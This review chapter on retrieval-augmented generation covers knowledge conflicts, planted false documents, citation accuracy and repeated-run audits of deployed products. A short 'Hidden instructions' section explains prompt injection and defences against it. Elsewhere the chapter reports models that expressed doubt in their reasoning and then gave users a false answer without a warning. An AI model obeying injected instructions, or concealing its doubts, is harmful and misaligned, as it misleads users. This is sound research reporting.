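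*Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has the model choose between the two methods before it retrieves anything. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a cheaper compromise for their factory, which is to identify the machine first and then load only its manual. The model would still read a whole manual, but not the two for machines the worker isn't using.

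## Does the model use the retrieved text or its own memory?

If a system retrieves a passage that credits Paul Kaye as Thoros of Myr and then answers "Paul Kaye", the name may have come from the passage, or the model may have known it from training and would have given the same answer without any passage. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 RAG model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

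Whether a model uses the retrieved text or its own memory matters when the two disagree. A model that answers from memory will keep giving the old answer after an editor has updated the document. Its accuracy on questions it already knows does not reveal this problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that no evaluation of a single run can show where an answer came from, because that depends on what the model would have answered with different data. Evaluators therefore have to change the text and run the model again.

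### One question, several conditions

The full test compares the model's closed-book answer with its answers when it has the retrieved text, the gold evidence (the passage known to contain the answer), and text from which someone has removed or contradicted that evidence. Two invented models might respond to "Who plays Thoros of Myr?" like this:

| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
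| The question alone | "I don't know" | Paul Kaye |
| Search results that include the right passage | Paul Kaye | Paul Kaye |
| The right passage alone | Paul Kaye | Paul Kaye |
| Search results without the right passage | "I don't know" | Paul Kaye |
| The right passage, altered to name Martin Hale | Martin Hale | Paul Kaye |

Suppose two models are asked who plays a role, and Model A relies on the retrieved text while Model B relies on its memory. An ordinary accuracy test would rate them equal because it uses only search results that include the right passage. Model B looks better when the passage names the wrong actor. But if the producers had recast the role and the passage were true, Model B would be wrong because it would still answer from memory.

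Comparing the scores over many questions also shows where a system fails. The gain from closed-book answering to answering with retrieved text measures what retrieval adds. Any further gain from gold evidence measures what the retriever missed, and any remaining errors come from the generator or from faulty reference answers.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024) introduced FRAMES, a test set suited to these comparisons. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, it has 824 questions that each need between two and fifteen Wikipedia articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40% correctly without retrieval and 66% with several steps of retrieval. Retrieval added 26 points, but up to 40 of the 66 points could have come from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher with gold evidence than with its own searches.

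Answers also vary between identical runs, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the evidence mattered. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* therefore includes an edit that should make no difference, such as rewording. An answer counts as grounded in the evidence if it stays the same after that edit, changes or comes with a warning when the support is removed, and switches when the data support a different answer.

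### Removing or replacing the evidence

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran such a test on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. They gave each model five passages and told it to answer only from them. They then chose one passage, preferably one that the model reported using and that came from an article marked as evidence. They removed it, replaced it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or included it twice. These are the shares of correct answers (%), from 200 questions for Qwen3 and 100 for GPT-5.2:

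| Change to the chosen passage | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| Removed | 28.5 | 48.0 |
| Replaced | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Included twice | 58.5 | 67.0 |

In one example, Qwen3 correctly gave 9,984 as the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. Without the passage about the county, it answered "Unknown". Across the questions, losing one passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval for Qwen3, which answered 22% correctly with no passages. GPT-5.2 still got 48% right after losing a passage, but Jain and Vedam did not test it without any passages, so its remaining correct answers could have come from memory or from the other four passages.

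Removing one passage at a time can understate how much a model depends on the retrieved text. Jain and Vedam tested 51 questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Removing either passage alone lowered F1 by about 0.2, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. On seven of the questions, removing either passage alone did not lower the model's score, but the model failed when both were removed.

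The same problem affects tests on agents. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trace faults in data systems to their cause, hides each important piece of evidence when an agent reaches it. The agents' answers changed only modestly. They may have found the same information elsewhere, or they may not have been using the hidden evidence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't include a repeated run with nothing hidden, which would have shown how often answers change by chance.

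Memory can also help a model reason about a text that contains everything it needs. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the text's structure and the reasoning the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7 points, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points.

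The models did worse on the invented versions, though they should have done equally well on both if they were relying only on the text. But when they got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to make the reasoning easier, so a high score on well-known documents may overstate how well a model will read a company's private ones.

### When memory and text disagree

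*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict. The retrieved text can contradict the model's memory, retrieved passages can contradict each other, and the model's memory can be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when someone rephrases the question.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied conflicts between text and memory. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and made altered copies of the documents. A test with only false documents would reward a model for ignoring every document, so they also counted how often a model clung to its own wrong answer when the document was right (%):

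| Model | Adopted a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |

All four models made the first mistake far more often than the second. In some of the remaining cases, a model gave an answer that matched neither source.

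The models were more likely to reject a false document if its claim was far from the truth. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, although the reference answer was 30 mg. With the correct document, it changed its answer to 30 mg. It also accepted a document altered to say 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. This was only a tendency, since it also rejected a document that said 12 mg. Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability.

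Newer models still adopt many false claims. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and replaced the answers in the search results with false ones. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time. They adopted made-up names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 12.6% of the time.

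Search agents are meant to use search results, so switching to a plausible false answer is more telling when a model had answered the question correctly without searching. Models switched 56.4% of the time in these cases. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 switched on 33% to 40% of the questions they had known. The test was severe because each question had one fixed false answer and another search would often return the same claim.

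Some models detected the conflict. Yang and colleagues found reasoning in which a model expressed doubt about a result and wrote the correct answer, then gave the user the false answer without a warning.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than anything the model knows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. These are the shares of answers that followed the false sentence (%):

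| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Once GPT-5.5 had committed to an answer, it abandoned that answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% about popular ones. Llama rejected some absurd claims, including one that an Assyrian king was the father of US senator Rand Paul.

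The near-total deference in the first column is less alarming because GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly to begin with, and a model may reasonably treat a sentence in the user's message as information the user wants it to use.

Researchers disagree about how easily text overrides a model's memory of facts that change often, which most need retrieval. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false answers more often for fast-changing facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that such facts were the hardest to override with text, and that a fact's changeability predicted this difficulty better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered, but the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not.

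The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Many of the fast-changing answers in Yang and colleagues' test probably postdate the models' training, so the models had no memorized answers to use instead of the retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change.

### Neither full trust nor full distrust

Deferring to the retrieved text is a tempting rule because it can come close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose retrieved passages are right 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Always following the text gives 95% accuracy, and always relying on memory gives 60%. A model that always picked the right source when either was right would reach 98%, only three points more than following the text, because both would be wrong 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.40).

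But the most important cases can be far from the average. If someone has planted a false document on a subject, the chance that a passage on that subject is right may be close to zero. Fully trusting retrieved text can also lead a model to accept nonsense. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines models given medical evidence in which an absurd word, such as "toaster", replaces the name of a treatment. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions.

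A model that fully distrusted retrieved text would gain nothing from retrieval and would keep every outdated fact from its training, such as the football clubs that the closed-book T5 got wrong. Telling a model to use its own knowledge, as Jeripity Venkata did, would protect it from false retrieved text but also stop it from learning from accurate text. This instruction changes which source the model follows without helping it judge which one is right.

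Training can fail in a similar way. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for sensitivity to any retrieved text can make it rely on unhelpful passages and lower its accuracy. The reward has to favour reliance on passages that support the answer, but most datasets lack the labels needed to identify those passages directly.

### Finding the evidence and failing to use it

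A model can also have the right text in front of it, with no conflict at all, and still get the answer wrong. Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, asked agents to turn clinical trial protocols into structured data. A protocol is the plan for a trial, and half of these ran to 122 pages or more. One task was to copy the schedule table, which marks the tests and treatments that patients get at each visit. The researchers recorded which pages each agent opened and scored its marks with F1, which penalises both missing and misplaced ones:

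| Model | Pages with the evidence that it opened (%) | Schedule F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.2 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.9 | 47.5 |

Opus 4.6 opened more of the evidence than GPT-6 Astra but scored 32 points lower. The models also differ in how well they read a table, so the gap doesn't show that opening pages hurts. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 86.0%. The table's structure was the main problem in 58.9% of the failed runs on this task, and the agent usually put marks in the wrong cells. One misread merged cell could shift every later mark on the page. Another 37.5% of failures came from missing the right pages.

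Copying plain text also caused errors. In 88.0% of failed runs on trial eligibility rules, the mistakes were mainly copying errors. Agents altered a number in 308 of the nearly word-for-word copies and a comparison sign in 167. One wrote "more than 100 meters" where the protocol required at least 100, which would exclude a patient who could walk exactly that far.

Lin and colleagues reduced such mistakes by having a new session of the same model compare each draft with the protocol and report errors for the agent to fix. This raised Qwen3.8-27B's F1 on these rules from 72.2% to 82.3%. The check made no difference on a task where the agent had to identify the disease under study, because the typical error there was a misunderstanding, which the same model may well repeat on a second reading.

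Search agents sometimes don't open the document they need. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested agents on 540 questions that each depended on a particular paper. When the agents switched to keyword search, the share of questions they got wrong without the paper ever appearing in their results fell from 62% to 12%, but accuracy rose by less than seven points. In 277 cases, the paper appeared in the results, but the agent didn't open it and answered incorrectly.

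Improving the evidence in the prompt may also do little to improve answers. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing passages from long conversations for 108 multi-hop questions. The better set of passages raised the share of fully correct answers from 61.1% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the prompt had every necessary passage, 89.5% of answers were at least partly correct, compared with 71.4% otherwise, though questions with complete evidence may also have been easier.

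### Planted documents

False documents can reach a collection by accident or because someone wants to mislead its readers. *DRNOISE* (2026) measures the damage that one of them can do. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that an agent can work out by combining ordinary records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. No single record states the answer. The benchmark then adds one document that directly states a wrong answer and leaves all the true records in place:

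| Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

In every run with the false document, GPT-5.4 also retrieved at least one true record. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and collected a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. The test is close to a worst case, because the wrong answer was easy to find and the right one took work. In a follow-up run, the researchers replaced one of each task's two chains of true records with a report that stated the right answer directly, and GPT-5.4's score with the false document rose from 12 to 63.

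In the gold-evidence condition, GPT-5.4 received all the original records directly, without searching, and answered all 100 tasks correctly. With the false document added, it answered 91 correctly. It could therefore usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records, and its main weakness was that it stopped collecting evidence once it had seen an answer.

A general instruction to check the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. More specific instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 64 and 67. Those instructions were written with the benchmark's trick in mind, so the higher scores probably overstate what a designer could achieve without knowing about the false document in advance. Signs of a source's quality gave limited protection. The model adopted the false answer on 54.3% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the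 claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, and on 82.7% when it came from an official-looking audit report.

Yang and colleagues also found that instructing models to verify worked best overall. It reduced how often models adopted false results from all three tools tested (web search, a code runner and a subagent), while largely preserving accuracy when the results were true. Labelling a search result as unreliable made every model tested less likely to adopt it, but this requires someone to know which results are unreliable. Further training brought only limited gains.

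Systems that divide research among several agents may be especially vulnerable to false claims. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a model asked a subagent to read a long document. When the subagent's report contained a false claim, the model adopted the claim 94.7% of the time. A lead agent that sees only its subagents' summaries cannot check them against the original text.

Even true documents can mislead an agent if they answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) reports that adding such documents lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 points on average. On one benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. In a sample of 100 questions, the added documents appeared in both agents' search results every time, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Opening fewer documents can therefore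 protect an agent here, although it caused failure in the search for scientific papers.

### Hidden instructions

Retrieved text can also contain instructions aimed at the model, such as an order to ignore the user's question. Researchers call this prompt injection. It is a risk because the user's request and the retrieved text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and a model trained to follow instructions may also follow instructions in a web page.

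*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats hidden instructions as a separate threat from false content and excludes them from its tests, and the false documents in *DRNOISE* contain no hidden instructions. The accuracy losses above therefore don't measure this risk. Defences against false claims may not work against hidden instructions, because comparing a claim with other records can show that it is false, but an instruction contains no claim to compare.

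Developers can train models to treat retrieved text only as information, or filter passages before the model reads them, but either method can miss an instruction in the text. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage even when the model obeys such an instruction. For example, the agent might need the user's approval before it sends a message or changes a file. WebGPT's restricted browser also limited what the model could do.

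## How reliable are deployed systems and their citations?

In the experiments described so far, researchers could change the retriever, the passages or the prompt. Companies that sell finished products rarely allow this, so outside researchers audit the products by submitting questions and grading the answers. They can check whether an answer is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the system gives the same answer when asked again. A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

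### Citation precision and citation recall

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a museum in four sentences (the details are invented):

| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1905. | The museum's history page | Yes | Yes |
| Entry costs £8. | A price list from 2022 | Yes | No, the price is now £10 |
| It closes on Mondays. | Another museum's website | No | Yes |
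| It has a café. | None | – | Yes |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, here two out of three, or 67%. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation, here two out of four, or 50%. If the chatbot had cited only the history page, precision would have been 100% and recall 25%.

Three of the four sentences are true, and the false one has a citation that supports it. A reader who checked the price list would become more confident in the wrong price. Neither score measures whether the model used the cited page to write the sentence.

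Some evaluators now grade whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation supports it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a language model judge both for each claim. The model may use any available source to judge whether the claim is true, but only the originally cited page to judge the citation.

### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products that search legal databases and answer lawyers' questions: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests, so they could not select the ones that produced errors. The set included bar exam questions, questions about rules that differ between courts or have changed, and questions with a false premise.

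Lawyers' questions rarely have a one-word answer, so the researchers graded every response by hand. They called a response accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. A response was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It was incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another grader regraded 48 responses and agreed on 85.4% of them.

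| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 17 |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement was enough for a response to count as a hallucination, so longer answers had more chances to be counted as one.

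Many of the errors came with a link to a real case. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled. The linked case was still valid law and did describe that standard. Westlaw reported that one court had found a restriction on a building's use potentially unenforceable, when the court had reversed that finding.

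Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw wrote the text first, then added citations and left out cases that its own database flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false were the hardest for a lawyer to check, because Westlaw didn't cite the cases behind them.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis later said it had not promised perfection, only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. This claim is true if it means that each link leads to a real document. Thomson Reuters denied the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, then granted it after they released their first results.

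The researchers tested the products between March and May 2024. LexisNexis has since released a second generation of Lexis+ AI, so these error rates may be out of date.

### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, including "Who is the Pope?", to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

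At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of responses, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources.

| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant sourcing problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
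| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Gemini did poorly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses, so a test that graded only accuracy would have scored them about equally.

Outdated information was a common error. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT cited an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Assistants also altered or invented quotations, and 12% of responses with direct quotes had a significant problem with the quotes.

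The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of responses with a significant problem in its own set fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This is only a rough measure of progress. The BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity the first time and free versions the second, which probably made the second test harder. But the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

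The audit covered the free versions available in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By October 2025, OpenAI had moved free users to a basic version of GPT-5. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity did not immediately respond to Al Jazeera's questions about the findings. Reuters cited earlier statements by OpenAI and Microsoft that they were working to reduce hallucinations, and a claim on Perplexity's website that one of its research modes was 93.9% accurate.

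The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures.

For a test from August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

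By contrast, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published a correction they could have retrieved. These tests used questions chosen to mislead, whereas the EBU and BBC used questions that audiences had searched for, so the results don't show whether ordinary news answers have improved since 2025.

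### Citations in deep-research reports

A deep-research report can contain dozens of citations, and few readers will check them all. The easiest check is whether each link leads to a real page, but this catches only a small share of citation errors.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when working on unsolved problems in biomedicine, checking first whether the sources existed and then whether they supported the claims. Only about 35 citations (0.7%) pointed to papers or trials that did not exist. But of the 4,649 real citations that went on to the second check, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. At these rates, a report with 30 citations would have about five that did not support their claims, though all 30 would probably point to real sources.

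Nearly all of the citation identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were real (99.6% and 99.8%), compared with 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1. Most of the invented ones from GLM-5.1 were clinical trial registration numbers, which the model produced from memory instead of looking up.

These were open models in a research setting. Published figures for commercial products range widely. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep-research agents by splitting each answer into statements and comparing them with the listed sources. Citation accuracy, which is close to what this section calls precision, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Many statements had no support in any of the system's listed sources. The deep-research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still gave one-sided answers to contested questions.

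Another benchmark, DRBench, consists of 100 PhD-level research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy on DRBench of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The gap between these figures and Venkit's may be due to differences in the questions and grading as much as in the products. Both sets of results are for 2025 systems, which the companies may have changed since.

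*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to pages on the right topic can give readers false confidence, because the claims may still be wrong. A citation can also be accurate but point to the wrong publisher. Columbia University researchers tested eight AI search engines for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* and found that the tools invented some links and cited republished copies of articles instead of the originals.

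### The same question ten times

All of these audits graded one response per question from each product. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested how much a single response can hide. They work at Adobe and studied a deployed agent that answers questions about software products. They asked it 739 questions, ten times each, and kept the model, tools, documents and settings the same. Each question had one documentation page that answered it, and they recorded whether the agent retrieved that page:

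| How often the agent found the right page | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| In all ten runs | 50.9 |
| In some runs but not others | 18.5 |
| In none | 30.6 |

The agent found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions. Across all 7,390 runs, it found the page 61.5% of the time, roughly what a single-run test would give.

That figure is a fair estimate of average performance, but it overstates how many questions the agent handles reliably. Of the 61.5%, 50.9 points came from questions the agent succeeded on in all ten attempts. The other 10.6 points, about one success in six, came from questions it succeeded on in that run but failed at least once in ten attempts. A company that tested each question once and marked the successes as working would get complaints about some of them.

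Gupta and colleagues also compared the answers. For each question they took all 45 possible pairs of runs and had a language model judge whether the two answers were equivalent. In 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, they were not. The researchers then went through the two records step by step to find where the runs first differed:

- In 43.9% of these pairs, it was in the searching. Most often one run had sent more queries in the first round than the other, which alone accounted for 20.1%.
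- In 18.0%, the runs had searched in the same way and differed only in the final text.
- In 17.0%, it was in the model's reasoning.
- In 12.2%, one run had taken more steps.
- The rest differed in their choice of tools or collections (5.9%) or in other ways (3.0%).

The earliest difference between two runs may not be what makes their answers differ. For example, they might send different numbers of queries but retrieve the same page, then read it differently. Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing the number of first-round searches for each question, but have not tested whether this would make the answers more consistent.

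In 185 pairs, the two runs searched in the same way but stated contradictory facts. For example, when asked what a development sandbox is, the agent said in one run that users cannot reset production sandboxes and in another that they can, with caution.

Retrieving the right page is also only a stand-in for a correct answer, because another page may contain the same information.

### Temperature zero

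One obvious remedy is to make the model less random by lowering its temperature, which controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it should always pick the most likely token.

Ning and colleagues tested this on 96 questions. They gave the model the same retrieved documents each time, so only the writing of the answer could vary. The 14.3% disagreement rate mentioned earlier was at a temperature of 0.7, and it fell to 3.4% at a temperature of zero.

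This does not solve the problem for a whole agent, because most runs in the Adobe study diverged before the final answer. Temperature zero can also make searching more consistent, though not perfectly so. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, pairs of repeated runs at temperature zero selected exactly the same evidence for 91.7% to 99.1% of questions. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes three systems that each answered 20 questions three times at temperature zero. The grade changed between attempts in 9 of the 60 combinations of question and system. Seven of these came from a system that turns questions into database queries, and none came from ordinary dense retrieval. A test that asks each question only once could record an honest refusal where another attempt would have produced a false statement.

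Consistent answers can still be wrong. *SupportChain* (2026) reports that four runs of one method agreed on 40.1% of MuSiQue questions. F1 was 81.1 on those questions and 50.9 on the others, so agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. On PopQA, the four runs agreed on 83.9% of questions, but F1 on those was only 63.0. Setting the temperature to zero may remove a useful warning, because an unsure model will repeat its best guess instead of giving varied answers.

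### More runs or more questions?

Ning and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, which is how to tell whether one search strategy is better than another without spending too much. Their estimate of the uncertainty in such a comparison is

variance ≈ σ_Q² / Q + σ_T² / (Q × T) + σ_R² / (Q × T × R)

Q is the number of questions, T is the number of times the agent searches for each one, and R is the number of answers it writes from each set of results. The three σ² terms measure how much the difference between the strategies varies across questions, searches and answers. Writing more answers reduces only the last term, while adding questions reduces all three.

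They compared three ways of spending about 34 million tokens. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Asking more questions gave the most precise comparison. Setting the temperature to zero made the answers much more consistent but barely changed the precision (a standard error of 2.38 points against 2.36). The study covers one pair of strategies and one family of models, so the best split may differ for others.

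This advice doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because the two studies have different purposes. Asking many questions is a more efficient way to find out which system is better on average, but checking whether a user can rely on getting the same answer tomorrow requires asking the same question repeatedly.

When a test has few questions, even the averages from a single run can mislead. *MARO* (2026) compares systems on 90 answerable questions about Korean policy reports, scored from 0 to 2. In the first run, one system led three others by 0.14 to 0.19 points, so its more elaborate design seemed to give it a clear advantage. In the next two runs, its lead over those three shrank to between 0.00 and 0.11 points. Three more systems that had trailed it in the first run beat it in both later runs.

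### Does retrieval make deployed products more reliable?

Audits like these measure how often a product fails, but they seldom test the same product with retrieval switched off. An assistant that gets 20% of news answers badly wrong with search might get 40% wrong without it, or only 10%. Few field studies make this comparison, and those that come close compare systems that also differ in other ways.

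Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without search, and it hallucinated more often than all three legal products. The comparison is fairly informative for Westlaw's tool because that tool appears to run on GPT-4. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer when it should have declined. When they counted only direct responses, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and only Lexis+ AI had a clear advantage. Much of the benefit for Ask Practical Law AI therefore seems to have come from answering less often.

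In news chatbots, however, the adoption of live web search coincided with more false answers. According to the EBU and BBC, NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted search. Over the same year, the rate at which they gave false information on news topics nearly doubled, which NewsGuard linked to the drop in refusals. This fits the laboratory finding that search makes models more willing to answer unanswerable questions. But the companies also changed their models during that year, so search may not be the only cause.

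Gupta and colleagues did make a comparison within one company, though between more retrieval and less. They ran the Adobe agent against a simpler system that searched once and then answered (all figures in %):

| | One search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right page | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Claims judged correct | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Claims supported by the retrieved documents | 95.7 | 82.9 |
| Completeness of the answer | 74.4 | 97.0 |

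The agent found the right page no more often, and it kept searching in 89.8% of the runs where it did find it. Its answers were far more complete, but more of their claims lacked support in the documents. A company would have to decide whether fuller answers or ones that customers can check would serve them better. GPT-4o assigned the quality scores, and the researchers did not compare them with human judgments.
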